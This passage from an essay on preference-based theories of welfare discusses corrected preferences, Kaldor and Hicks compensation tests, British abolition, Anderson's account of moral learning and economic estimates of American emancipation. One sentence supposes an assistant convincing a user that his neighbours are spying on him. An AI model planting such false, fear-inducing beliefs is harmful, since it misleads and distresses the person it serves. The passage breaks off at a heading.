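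Behavioural economists often try to work out what people would choose without such influences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes a rational agent with settled preferences, inside a psychological shell that stops it from satisfying them. Nobody has described the psychology of this inner agent, or explained why it would have settled preferences about things like mugs.

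Complete self-control is an especially awkward standard. With it, Dan would be reading his book by ten o'clock, but the ashamed man from the last section would also stay away from his partner.

Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are harmless. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and a confusing tariff leads someone to buy from the more expensive one, it is fair to call that a mistake. They had also counted Hausman among the supporters of the approach, as someone who would use corrected preferences to measure welfare, though he has serious reservations about nudges. In their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse it. A measure of welfare doesn't have to be right about everyone, so the objection is less of a problem for an economist who wants a reasonable estimate than for one who thinks welfare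 consists in satisfying corrected preferences.

Preference theorists can reply that their standards are procedural. They can require that a person have true beliefs, a night's sleep and no pressure to decide quickly, without saying what the person should end up wanting, so the result is still a preference theory. This works well when the problem is a false belief. If an assistant has convinced a user that his neighbours are spying on him, an investigator doesn't need a theory of the good life to find out whether they are.

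It works less well for states of mind. Dan has few false beliefs about his evenings, so a theorist who sides with what he wants at breakfast has to appeal mostly to his being calmer then. But calm suits some desires better than others. People in love or enjoying a party are rarely calm, and what they want then isn't a mistake. Even accurate information can put people off good things. A surgeon who vividly pictures everyone's insides at dinner will enjoy the evening less, though nothing is wrong with the dinner or the company. A theorist who favours calm choices has therefore added a modest value judgement to her theory.

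She could instead let each person set the standard. Dan can say that he wants his breakfast choices to count, and the analyst can then discard his evening ones at his request. This seems to be the best reply for compulsive scrolling. It requires no outside view of how Dan should live, and it remains a preference theory. The regress isn't much of a practical problem either. Frankfurt is right that if Dan has no doubts about wanting to read more, nobody needs to ask him for a third-order preference.

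However, other people may have shaped the standard a person endorses. The ashamed man would tell the analyst to count his resolutions and ignore his visits. Watson makes a similar point about Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which society conditions citizens from birth and they might act on exactly the desires they want to act on. He admits that indoctrination is also a problem for his own theory. Watson's distinction between wanting and valuing would help the ashamed man if he had stopped believing what his family taught him. His guilt would then be left over from his upbringing, like the discomfort of someone who no longer objects to divorce but still can't face getting one. The distinction wouldn't help if he still believes his family's teaching, because his shame would then reflect what he values.

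Leo, the willing addict, wouldn't want any of his preferences discarded. A theory based on his endorsement therefore implies that his evenings are good for him. That isn't absurd, and many people would say the same of a man hopelessly devoted to his garden. A critic who thinks Leo is wasting his life needs a reason that Leo doesn't accept.

A preference theorist can also point out that every theory of value, including her critics' theories, has to start with some judgement. Edelman and colleagues say that a model of value should take a stance on what values are. They suggest, among other things, treating a new value as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, and somebody has to recognise the error. So needing a judgement from outside is not a fault peculiar to preference theories. But a theorist who gives this reply can no longer claim that preferences are enough.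 Her theory is a mixed one, and the remaining question is how much of its verdict depends on preferences. In Dan's case nearly all of it does, because the only judgement she adds is one that he shares. In the ashamed man's case, she first has to decide that there is nothing shameful about his relationship, and his preferences about it then add little.

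## Britain's abolition of slavery

Dan can tell an analyst which of his conflicting preferences he wants to count, but nobody can settle the slavery example that way, because the Britons who accepted slavery and those who later rejected it were mostly different people. Parliament also didn't consult enslaved people, to whom the question mattered most, in either generation.

### The Acts of 1807 and 1833

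In 1783 a London court heard the case of the *Zong*, a slave ship whose crew had thrown 133 enslaved Africans overboard to claim the insurance. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Mansfield, compared the killings to throwing horses overboard. The House of Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition for abolition that same year, but within a decade it voted overwhelmingly for abolition (Morgan 2010).

Campaigners formed local groups across Britain, flooded Parliament with petitions and organised a boycott of sugar grown by enslaved workers. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), a conservative reaction to the French Revolution then held the movement back for some years. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an Act to end slavery in most British colonies.

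Enslaved people also helped force abolition by rebelling. On Christmas Day 1831, tens of thousands of workers in Jamaica, led by a Baptist deacon named Samuel Sharpe, stopped work. Fires broke out two days later, and the planters' militia put down the rising after about a week. The authorities executed several hundred people under martial law, and one missionary guessed that militiamen had murdered as many as 2,000 more. White mobs then attacked missionaries, which increased the pressure on Parliament to act.

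The 1833 Act provided £20 million, more than a third of the government's annual budget. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that this money was compensation for the slave owners, though some of the people the Act freed thought it had bought their freedom. The freed people got neither money nor land. When the Act took effect in 1834, only children under six became fully free, and the rest became "apprentices" who had to work unpaid for their former owners for most of the week. Apprenticeship lasted until 1838, the year in which Kelly's account of the campaign in *Anti-slavery movement, Britain* ends.

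### Two questions about progress

Edelman and colleagues claim that preference models make the rejection of slavery look like an arbitrary shift. They conflate two questions: whether abolition satisfied people's preferences better than slavery had, and whether the change in those preferences was itself an improvement.

Emancipation and an improvement in values could each have happened without the other. If sugar had become unprofitable, planters might have freed everyone they enslaved to save the cost of feeding them, without changing their view of slavery. The enslaved people would have got what they wanted, but nobody's values would have improved. Alternatively, every voter in Britain could have come to hate slavery without Parliament ever voting to abolish it, leaving people enslaved despite the improvement in values.

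A preference theorist who counts enslaved people's preferences equally with everyone else's will probably find that abolition was a large gain, without assuming that anyone's preferences changed. But economists who assess policies usually use a test based on money instead of counting everyone equally, and that test gives strange results for abolition.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed ways to judge a reform that helps some people and harms others, without comparing one person's happiness with another's. A reform passes Kaldor's test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they actually pay them nothing.

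Suppose Isaac is an enslaved field worker in Jamaica, and his owner wouldn't give him up for less than £100. Isaac has saved £5 from selling vegetables. If he were free, he could spare £2 a year from his wages, and a lender who charged 5% interest might advance him £30 against 28 years of those payments. Freeing him fails the test because he can offer at most £35, which is less than his owner would accept.

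Isaac would give up everything he has and much of what he will ever earn. His offer is small because the planter keeps him poor by taking the product of his work. A more generous lender might advance the whole £100, but to repay it Isaac would have to hand over about as much of his labour as he does now.

Now suppose that the law already recognises Isaac as his own owner, and the planter wants to enslave him.

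| | The planter owns Isaac | Isaac owns himself |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Free him | Enslave him |
| Most the winner would pay | £35 | £100 |
| Least the loser would accept | £100 | No sum is enough |
| Result of Kaldor's test | He stays enslaved | He stays free |

Isaac prefers freedom to slavery just as strongly in both columns, which differ only in what he owns. His willingness to pay can't exceed the money he can raise, but his willingness to accept has no upper limit, because he can turn down any offer. The similar gap between students' prices in the mug experiment looks like a mistake because owning a mug hardly changes a student's wealth. For Isaac, the title to himself is worth more than everything else he could ever own, so the gap isn't irrational. But anyone who applies the test must first decide who owns Isaac, which is what the abolitionists and the planters disagreed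 about.

Under Hicks's version, a reform passes if the losers could not bribe the winners to give it up. The planter would pay at most £100 to stop Isaac's emancipation, and Isaac wouldn't take it. Emancipation therefore passes Hicks's test but fails Kaldor's. The economist Tibor Scitovsky suggested in 1941 that a change should have to pass both. By his standard, neither freeing Isaac nor enslaving him again is an improvement, so economists who used it could not say whether slavery or emancipation is better.

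Economists mostly use these tests for projects and rules such as bridges and pollution limits. The sums involved are usually small compared with people's wealth, so what people would pay and what they would accept as compensation should be fairly close. The tests work worst for changes in who owns what, and the abolition of slavery is an extreme case.

An economist could try to rescue Kaldor's test by counting everyone who cares about Isaac. Suppose that by 1833 sympathetic people in Britain would together pay £70 to see him free. With his own £35, the total is £105, and emancipation passes the test. If the British public would have paid only £10 in 1783, emancipation would have failed. Isaac's life and wishes could be the same at both dates, but his freedom would count as a gain only once enough well-off people cared about it.

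Parliament's payment of £20 million to slave owners doesn't show that abolition passed Kaldor's test, because the government raised the money through loans that taxpayers had to repay, and nobody found out how much they would have given willingly. The sum was also less than the full value that the sugar industry put on the people it enslaved. The owners got several more years of unpaid work too, so the apprentices in effect provided part of the compensation for their own freedom.

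Isaac's ranking was clear throughout. The problem came from measuring its strength by what he could pay, which is the method economists most often use. The critics are right about that method, but they are wrong if they mean that no use of preferences could show abolition to be a gain.

### What a reversed ranking leaves out

The second question is about the change of mind in Britain. On the slave trade, the Commons went from

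1783: continue ≻ abolish

to

1807: abolish ≻ continue

This record doesn't even show that anyone changed his mind. Suppose 60 voters out of 100 support slavery, and a reform then gives the vote to 50 more people, who all oppose it. The majority goes from 60–40 in favour to 90–60 against, though nobody has changed his mind. Something like this may have helped in Britain. People with little stake in slavery and different values from the old elite were gaining influence through industry, and Parliament widened the franchise in 1832, the year before it voted to end slavery.

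British opinion was also divided. The University of South Wales' *Cardinal Newman* describes a sermon in which John Henry Newman, now a Catholic saint, claimed that abolitionists had no warrant for using the gospel to condemn slavery. He gave the sermon a little more than a year after slavery ended in the sugar islands.

A ranking can also stay the same while the values behind it change. In *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, Ryrie (2015) writes that most people in the eighteenth century regarded slavery as a fact of life and a tolerable evil. As Protestant activists attacked it more forcefully, other Protestants began to defend it in more idealistic terms. A man who thought slavery a regrettable necessity and a grandson who thought it part of God's plan would both rank it above abolition. Most people would say the grandson's values were worse, but the two rankings would not show the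 difference.

A preference theorist can improve the record by noting who held each preference and when, and by asking people which of their preferences they stand by. This would show who changed their minds, but not that they were right to. Judging between someone's earlier and later preferences is difficult even when we can ask them.

### Anderson on moral learning

In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Elizabeth Anderson (2014) observes that very few people thought slavery was wrong three hundred years ago. She agrees that the later change was progress, but looks for evidence of this in how people came to change their minds, without assuming that our present beliefs are correct.

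She addresses the question in her lecture *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014). The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises her argument, which begins with John Newton, the author of *Amazing Grace*. Newton captained slave ships, and tortured and killed people on his voyages. He was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about any of it. He came to see it with horror only later, when abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade.

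According to Anderson, powerful people tend to confuse their own interests with what is right, and because they can impose their rules on everyone else, they rarely find out that the rules are unacceptable. In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she compares this to wishful thinking in medicine. Doctors who hope a drug works are liable to see improvement in the patients who take it. Double-blind trials, in which neither doctor nor patient knows who got the drug, correct for that. We trust these trials more than the doctors' earlier impressions, even though a trial can still be wrong.

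She thinks moral beliefs need a similar correction. For her, the moral rules that people owe one another are ones that everybody could agree to live under. Reasoning in private is a poor way to find these rules, since a philosopher or a member of Parliament can't know what other people can accept. Her alternative goes roughly like this:

1. People who suffer under a rule refuse to go along with it, in ways that the powerful can't easily ignore.
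2. Others join them, and make it hard for the people who benefit to carry on as usual.
3. Society tries a different rule and finds out whether everyone affected can live with it.
4. If they can, we have reason to trust the new belief more than the old one, because it has survived criticism from people whom the old one silenced.

Britain fits this fairly well. The workers who followed Samuel Sharpe showed that they did not accept slavery, and the petitions showed that a large part of the British public didn't either. The third step came after emancipation, when Jamaica and other former slave societies had to work out what free labour meant. Freed people argued with their former owners over the terms of their work. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that these disputes gave freed people more freedom than many white abolitionists would have devised for them in theory, and partly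 corrected racist ideas about them.

Anderson's account also explains the difference between abolition and giving up hats. Hat-wearers hadn't been silencing people harmed by hats, so there was no bias to correct. The account also applies to reversals. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802, using troops against people who resisted. On Anderson's account, the restoration removed a check on the powerful and gave nobody a reason to trust the new policy.

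But organised protest isn't always a sign of learning. Anderson's interviewer remarks that the National Rifle Association, the American gun-rights group, now uses methods British abolitionists invented. Anderson agrees that social movements aren't progressive in themselves, and suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power. Most movements believe they do, so this test needs an independent way to establish who has the power and whether the complaint is true.

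A planter could also object that Anderson assumes what she set out to show. If morality consists of rules that everyone could accept, and "everyone" includes the people he enslaves, then slavery is already ruled out. He would be partly right, because she does assume that people who live under a rule have a say in whether it is acceptable. But that assumption is weaker than the claim that slavery is wrong, and many defenders of slavery seem to have shared it. They would hardly have insisted that enslaved people were content if they thought it didn't matter.

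The evidence that Anderson's process leads to better beliefs is also limited. Abolition is one success, but to judge the process we would need to know how often similar conflicts led societies to adopt worse beliefs. Anderson claims only that the process should make us more confident of a conclusion, which seems about as much as a few historical cases can support.

Much of her evidence consists of preferences, since a strike is a choice and a petition is a stated preference. She adds that some preferences deserve less trust than others because the people who held them profited from a rule and had never had to answer to those it harmed. A preference theorist could accept this reason and discount the planters' preferences, just as Bernheim and Rangel's analyst can set suspect choices aside. The theorist would then be relying on a judgement about power that doesn't come from the preferences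 themselves.

### Using people and respecting them

Anderson has another objection to treating abolition as a change of ranking. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. We value a tool by using it for our own purposes, and we can trade it for a better one. We respect a person by recognising that she has purposes of her own, which limit what we may do with her.

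Isaac's owner may value him highly in the first way. He might feed him well, call the doctor when he is ill and refuse £90 for him. If the price of sugar rose and the planter would no longer sell Isaac for less than £1,000, he would respect him no more than before. A planter who came to respect Isaac would stop thinking of him as something to buy and sell. If British people learned respect, a table of prices would not show it.

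A preference theorist can represent part of this by ranking every option in which someone owns Isaac below every option in which nobody does, whatever else the options contain. A person with that ranking would refuse any price. But a man too terrified of horses to keep one on any terms would have a ranking of the same form. The ranking shows that a person won't trade, but not whether the reason is respect or fear.

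The £20 million paid to slave owners complicates the distinction. Some abolitionists opposed compensation because it seemed to admit that people could be property. Others accepted it as necessary to pass the Act. People who pay a ransom don't believe that the kidnappers own the hostage, so the payment alone doesn't show how its supporters valued the people they were freeing.

### Did British values change much?

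Anderson assumes that values changed and that the change needs explaining. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Gary Becker, co-author of the theory of rational addiction, advise economists to assume that tastes are stable and similar across people. When behaviour changes, they say, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, because a change in tastes can "explain" anything.

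Their approach can account for some of what happened in Britain. Suppose that in 1770 a shopkeeper in Leeds would pay £1 to see the slave trade end, but doing anything useful about it would take £5 worth of his time and travel, so he does nothing. In 1790 a local committee brings a petition to his shop, and he signs it. His values haven't changed, but protesting now takes him much less time and travel.

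Some historians also explain abolition more by circumstances than by a change in moral feeling. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the campaign of the late 1780s to the conditions that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. Many people in Britain had disliked slavery well before then without organising against it. On this view, the puzzle is why they started to act on that dislike.

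The historian Eric Williams gave a more cynical explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that the slave colonies had become a burden on the British economy. According to The New York Review of Books' summary, the colonies had exhausted soil, heavy debts and inefficient labour, and survived on trade protections that led them to overproduce sugar. Williams granted that the abolitionists were brilliant propagandists, but thought that overproduction had made abolition necessary in 1807 and emancipation in 1833.

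Seymour Drescher replied to Williams in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's slave economy was still growing and valuable when Parliament banned the trade, and that it declined only afterwards, partly because of the ban. His title refers to the damage he thought Britain had done to its own interests. Many petitioners also acted against what Williams would have considered their interests. Manchester, for example, profited greatly from the slave trade, yet its people repeatedly mobilised against it. For decades after abolition, Britain also used its navy to suppress other countries' slave trading. Burnard reports in *Sir John Gladstone and the Debate over the Amelioration of Slavery* that historians are now less attracted to Williams's account of a long decline in which slavery was bound to end.

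If Stigler and Becker's approach were right about Britain, the critics would lose their example, because there would have been no change in values to call progress or fashion, only a response to new conditions. But a preference theorist who accepted this explanation would also have to deny that Britain had learned anything, and expect slavery to return if it became profitable enough. Drescher's evidence makes the explanation hard to accept for 1807, since slavery was still paying well when Parliament acted against it. The evidence doesn't show that people's basic tastes had changed, because a lasting concern for others could have had new effects once campaigners told the public what happened on slave ships. That would be a change in beliefs, though, and learning the truth about the ships is one of the clearest ways opinion could have improved.

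Williams may still be partly right, especially about 1833, and his explanation can be combined with Anderson's. If profit had kept people from seeing what was wrong with slavery, falling profits would have removed some of that bias. Merchants who no longer made money from sugar might have listened to the abolitionists for the first time. Losing the money would have been luck, but they could still have learned something from what they heard. Isaac's preference for freedom, meanwhile, would have been equally satisfied whether Parliament freed him out of conscience or to reduce the supply of sugar.

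## American emancipation, counting the preferences of the enslaved

In 1860 American slaveholders held about four million people in slavery, or 13% of the country's population. Preference theorists' best answer to the slavery example is to count the preferences of enslaved people along with everyone else's. This answer requires evidence of how much enslaved people wanted freedom, and a reason to count their preferences.

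### What enslaved and freed people chose

Enslaved people had few choices, and running away was a dangerous one. Hornbeck and Logan (2025) point out in *One Giant Leap* that most attempts failed and that slaveholders punished both the runaways and their families. Someone could long for freedom and still decide not to risk escaping, so the number of escapes in an ordinary year is a poor guide to how many people wanted to leave.

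The Civil War made it much easier to escape slavery. *After Slavery* (O'Brien 1981), a review of several histories of the period, reports that after 1863 most enslaved people fled to the Union army whenever it entered their neighbourhood. Those whom slaveholders trusted most were often among them. Stigler and Becker tell economists to look for this kind of change, in which people want the same thing as before but can get it more easily.

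A few enslaved people bought their freedom. Estimates of the average price of an enslaved person in 1860 range from about $430 to $750. Labour on free Southern farms earned about $40 a year per person, counting children, so the price was 11 to 19 years of a free person's average farm income. Hornbeck and Logan note that enslaved people would have paid more than the market price, but owners rarely gave them the chance and lenders wouldn't advance money against their future wages. The purchases that took place are therefore strong evidence of a wish for freedom, and their rarity doesn't count against it.

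After the war, freed people could choose how much to work. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that hours fell by 15% to 20% for Black men and by 40% to 55% for Black women. Women spent some of the extra time looking after their homes and children. At first, landowners tried to keep the plantations going by hiring freed people on annual contracts. *The Ex-Slave in the Post-Bellum South* (Ransom and Sutch, 1973) describes how the landowners insisted that Black workers needed strict controls and corporal punishment. Freed people disliked working in gangs under close supervision, and by 1870 most planters had given way and let them farm for a share of the crop.

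O'Brien summarises Ransom and Sutch's estimate that freed people received more than twice the share of their output that they had under slavery, but earned only 30% more because they produced less. They gave up a good deal of income in return for time and independence.

Multiplying the hours that freed people won back by the market wage would understate what freedom was worth to them, as Ng and Virts (1989) explain in *The Value of Freedom*. Suppose a slaveholder forced a woman to work 60 hours a week, and she chooses to work 35 once she is free. The wage is roughly what she would need to be paid to work a 36th hour. She would need much more to work a 60th, when she is exhausted and her children haven't eaten. The wage also leaves out freedoms such as choosing whom to marry.

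Historians disagree about how much freed people's working hours fell after emancipation. Part of the fall may have come from higher incomes, since people often work less when they earn more. But officials punished some freed people for refusing to sign labour contracts, which would have kept hours up. The fall in hours alone can't show exactly how much freed people valued freedom, but together with the flight to Union lines, it leaves little doubt that they preferred it to slavery.

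### Putting a price on slavery

Hornbeck and Logan treat slavery as an external cost, like pollution. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river may ignore the harm to people downstream, and a slaveholder could ignore most of the harm to the people he enslaved. Their calculation for one person over a year goes like this:

1. An enslaved person produces $60 worth of goods. The slaveholder spends $30 of this on food, housing and other upkeep, and keeps $30.
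2. A free person produces $40 worth and earns $40, which just makes up for the cost to him of doing the work.
3. Slavery costs the enslaved person an amount c, which includes the work and whatever else the researchers decide to count.
4. Emancipation therefore lowers output by $20 and lowers the human cost of producing it from c to $40. The gain is (40 − 60) − (40 − c), or c − 60.

The difficult part is choosing c. Hornbeck and Logan's lowest figure comes from contracts after emancipation, in which gang labour paid about 2.5 times the ordinary wage. This makes c at least $100. Their next figure adds $80 for the hours outside work, when enslaved people also had no control over their lives.

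Hornbeck and Logan's highest estimates use the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs. If someone would accept an extra 1% chance of dying in a year for an extra 150% of her salary, the value is 150 times her salary. For a person earning $40 a year, that is $6,000. They convert this to a yearly amount at 7% interest, so c is $420 a year and the gain from freeing one person is $360.

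| What the estimate counts | Yearly cost to each enslaved person | Total yearly gain | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang labour only | $100 | $0.16 billion | 3.8% |
| Gang labour and control of other hours | $180 | $0.48 billion | 12% |
| Value of life at 100 × $40 | $280 | $0.88 billion | 21% |
| Value of life at 150 × $40 | $420 | $1.44 billion | 35% |
| Value of life at 200 × $40 | $560 | $2.00 billion | 48% |
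| Value of life at 150 × $130 | $1,365 | $5.22 billion | 125% |

The estimates vary by a factor of more than 30, almost entirely because the researchers price the costs to enslaved people in different ways. An earlier draft by Hornbeck and Logan (2023) gave only the 35% figure in its summary, while the later version gives a range of 4% to 35%. Using an interest rate of 5% instead of 7% would also lower the 35% figure to about 23%. But even the lowest estimate is larger than an influential earlier estimate of what the United States gained from its whole railway network.

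The value-of-life method avoids asking how much money someone would accept to be enslaved, when most people would refuse any amount. Its drawback is that it relies on what free workers want to be paid for taking small risks. The gang-labour estimate draws most directly on freed people's own choices. It is also the smallest estimate, and it leaves out whippings, sexual abuse and the sale of children away from their parents.

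The last row of the table differs from the 35% row only in whose income it uses. The $40 is labour income on free Southern farms, and the $130 is average output per person nationwide. Using $40 values an enslaved person's life at about three-tenths of the average American's. This is a milder version of the problem with Isaac, the enslaved field worker who could offer only £35 for his freedom. Counting everyone's dollars equally does not count their preferences equally. Hornbeck and Logan say their totals measure economic surplus, not welfare.

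In *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation Really Mean?*, the economist Brad DeLong (2023) points out that the gain is what remains after subtracting the slaveholders' losses. In the 35% estimate, each freed person gains $390 a year and the slaveholder loses $30. For slavery to break even, a slaveholder's dollar would have to count 13 times as much as a freed person's. In the lowest estimate, the freed person gains $70, so the slaveholder's dollar would have to count about 2.3 times as much.

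Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of where people lived and worked in 1860. They estimate that slaveholders would have had to pay enslaved workers 1,192% more for them to agree to the work and places that slavery forced on them. They call this a lower bound because the model leaves out violence and humiliation. Free workers would have lost 0.7% from emancipation, because freed people would have competed with them for jobs in better places. Total output rises by 9.1% in their model, whereas Hornbeck and Logan assume that it falls. The difference is mainly that Allen and colleagues let freed people move into manufacturing and services and to the more productive North. But their model takes enslaved people's preferences from those of free workers, on the reasonable assumption that both groups would have made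 the same choices if both had been free.

### Counting people as inputs

Other economic historians have described emancipation as an economic loss. Southern farm output was about a third lower in 1880 than in 1860, and the South produced less from its workers, land and equipment. If economists count enslaved people only as labour, alongside mules and ploughs, a change that lets them rest looks like a fall in efficiency.

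Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974) is the best-known study of slave farms as efficient businesses. They estimated that slaveholders took about 10% of what enslaved people produced, and Ransom and Sutch later raised this to 50%. Hornbeck and Logan think both figures measure the wrong thing. An enslaved person could have received everything he produced and still have lost by being enslaved, because by their estimates he produced $60 worth while enslavement cost him $420. He received $30 in upkeep, which left 93% of that cost uncompensated.

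The older studies didn't entirely ignore this. Fogel and Engerman put a cost on the gang system, and Ransom and Sutch discussed the value of the time freed people gained. Their figures are also useful for understanding how slaveholders made money. They are misleading when people use them to show that slavery was good for "the economy", because that total leaves out the preferences of four million people.

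### Hare's islands

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that morality requires us to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, giving equal weight to equally strong preferences. An obvious objection is that this theory would justify slavery if other people gained enough from it. Hare replied in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979) with a story about two imaginary islands, Juba and Camaica.

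Hare imagines a benevolent elite in Juba that runs slave plantations for the good of everyone and allows no cruel punishments. The people of Camaica are free, but so poor that they regularly try to become slaves in Juba. Hare accepts that it could be right not to abolish slavery in these circumstances. If abolition made Juba like Camaica, the slaves would be worse off in their own judgment, and Hare has no separate principle of freedom to override that judgment.

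Hare didn't think we could learn much about real slavery from Juba. Given human nature, masters with that much power would almost certainly abuse it and gradually stop noticing. For Hare, slavery is wrong because in practice it makes people miserable. He also thought people should have a firm conviction against slavery rather than weigh its harms and benefits each time, because anyone who stands to profit can easily misjudge them. We have good reason to feel horror at Juba, since our moral feelings developed for a world without benevolent slaveholders. But for the same reason, he thought, those feelings can't refute a theory about such an unusual place.

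The story also depends on limiting the Camaicans' options. They prefer slavery in Juba to poverty at home, but they would presumably prefer to live under Juba's good management without being owned. Unless the plantations would fail without slavery, that third arrangement would be preferable under Hare's own theory. Like the students who never get to choose whether Instagram exists, the Camaicans may not have the option they want most.

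Hornbeck and Logan's method has the same implication in a harsher form. They calculate that slavery would have been economically efficient if the average enslaved person had been worth $5,600 to slaveholders. Unlike the people on the pleasant island, the enslaved people in this case suffer exactly as much as before, and the slaveholders make enough money to outweigh that suffering. Hornbeck and Logan say that slavery would still have been wrong, but they couldn't show why from their totals.

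A critic can fairly say that this makes the wrongness of slavery too dependent on the numbers. Even a well-treated slave in Juba depends on his master staying kind, and he might resent that more than hard work. A preference theorist can count his resentment. If he feels none, she has nothing to count, but the critic would say that the master is still wrong to own him.

### Preferences that shouldn't count

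Some people wanted slavery to continue for reasons other than money. Harsanyi, the economist who proposed counting people's "true" preferences, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that a social total should leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought our reason to satisfy other people's preferences is goodwill towards them, which doesn't require us to help one person hurt another.

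This exclusion makes little difference for a typical planter, who mostly wanted the income. Wanting money isn't malicious, so his preference stays in the total, and the enslaved people's preferences outweigh it. The exclusion could matter more for the other 27 million or so Americans. If each had been willing to pay about $54 a year to keep Black people beneath them, their preferences would have cancelled out the whole gain in Hornbeck and Logan's 35% estimate. That seems far-fetched when average output was $130 a person, but only about $6 each would have cancelled out the lowest estimate.

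The obvious objection to Harsanyi is that calling a preference "antisocial" is a moral judgement from outside the preferences. Someone has to decide that a wish to dominate is malice and not a legitimate interest in social order, which is how many slaveholders would have described it. Harsanyi can answer that the exclusion follows from goodwill, his reason for counting preferences at all. That makes the exclusion less arbitrary, but its moral justification then comes from goodwill rather than from the preferences themselves.

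In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a more even-handed rule that would set aside people's preferences about how others should fare. A planner could apply it without deciding which of those preferences are malicious. But it would remove an abolitionist's sympathy from the total as well as a racist's contempt. Hare instead counted even malicious preferences, trusting that in real life the victims' preferences would be stronger.

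### Why count everyone equally?

Critics can broaden the objection to Harsanyi by pointing out that the claim that equally strong preferences deserve equal weight is not itself anyone's preference between two options. Slaveholders also had strong preferences about whose wishes should count. Edelman and colleagues say that general moral principles support the move from slavery to universal dignity, and giving equally strong preferences equal weight looks very much like one of those principles.

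Harsanyi tried to derive it from a choice. Imagine choosing between two societies without knowing who you will be, with an equal chance of ending up in each person's place and with that person's tastes. Suppose there are ten people, and a score out of 100 shows how well each does by her own preferences:

| | One planter | Each of nine workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | 90 | 10 | 18 |
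| Freedom | 60 | 40 | 42 |

Someone who maximises expected utility would choose freedom, because with an equal chance of being each person, her expected utility is the average of everyone's scores. The scores must be comparable between people, and Harsanyi thought we could compare them by imagining ourselves in each person's place. But if she had a 95% chance of being the planter, she would choose slavery, because its expected utility would be about 86, against about 59 for freedom. The equal weights therefore come from the equal chances that Harsanyi gave her.

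A real planter already knows who he is and can decline the gamble. Harsanyi replies that the planter is then expressing only a personal preference. In his view, a moral preference is the one a person has when he makes himself think impartially. So equal counting does rest on preferences, but only on those that people have already corrected for selfishness.

Hare looked for the answer in the meaning of moral words. According to Coetzee's *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (1992), Hare argued that two formal features of moral language commit people to utilitarian solutions. Moral judgements are prescriptive, which means that anyone who sincerely accepts one is willing to act on it. They are also universalisable, so anyone who makes a judgement about one case must make the same judgement about every case with the same general features.

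If a planter says that he ought to keep a man enslaved, he must accept that someone ought to keep him enslaved if he were in that man's position and hated slavery as much as that man does. Hare thought that when the planter fully imagines this, he will come to want freedom in the imagined case as strongly as the man wants it in the real one. He then has to weigh that wish against his wish for profit, as he would weigh any two wishes of his own, and act on the stronger one.

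The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected in *Ethics* (1977) that Hare had made universalisability require too much. Moral language may rule out claiming a privilege just because I am me. It is a further step to say that I must put myself in your place, and another to say that I must take on your tastes and values. A planter could apply his racial rule to everyone, including himself if he turned out to be Black. Hare called such people fanatics, and expected few of them to remain once they had fully imagined being in the other person's position. A planter could also stop using words like "ought", and Hare accepted that logic alone couldn't force him to use them again.

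So neither argument would compel a determined planter to count enslaved people. But it is hard to see what would, since he could reject an appeal to human dignity just as easily. Nor do we have to weight everyone equally to conclude that American emancipation was a gain. In Hornbeck and Logan's 35% estimate, it is still a gain if a freed person's dollar counts for only a tenth of a slaveholder's. The preference theorist needs to assume that enslaved people matter a good deal, but this moral premise is much weaker than the conclusion that slavery is wrong.

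### Freedom without a change of heart

Counting enslaved people's preferences shows whether emancipation satisfied preferences better than slavery had, but not whether Americans' values improved. The history suggests that many Americans' values changed rather little. In O'Brien's summary of the historian Leon Litwack, planters admitted they had lost the war but kept insisting that slavery had been morally defensible. Most white Northerners still didn't regard Black people as equals, and the army's need for soldiers persuaded them more than any principle did.

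A preference theorist could also judge the change in values by the principle that everyone's preferences count equally. By that standard, a Northerner who began to give real weight to what Black people wanted had improved, but one who supported emancipation only to win the war had not. People who gave up hats did not change in this way. This is a good way to distinguish moral progress from fashion, but the standard is the principle of equal counting, and the preferences are only the facts the theorist applies it to.

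The difference between the two Northerners became important after the war. Ransom and Sutch conclude in *One Kind of Freedom* that freedom substantially raised Black Americans' economic welfare, but that the arrangements that replaced slavery held back further advance. The government had begun to redistribute land to freed people, but the programme collapsed in late 1865. Once the military emergency was over, the North became less committed to Black freedom and more concerned with restoring order, winning back white Southerners and protecting their property.

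## The contented slave and the problem of changed preferences

If we count enslaved people's preferences, American emancipation was a gain because they wanted to be free. Many defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people didn't want freedom. A man born into slavery who has never met a free Black person might sincerely say he is content. If people's wishes shrink to fit what others allow them, satisfying those wishes shows little about how well they are doing.

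### Sour grapes

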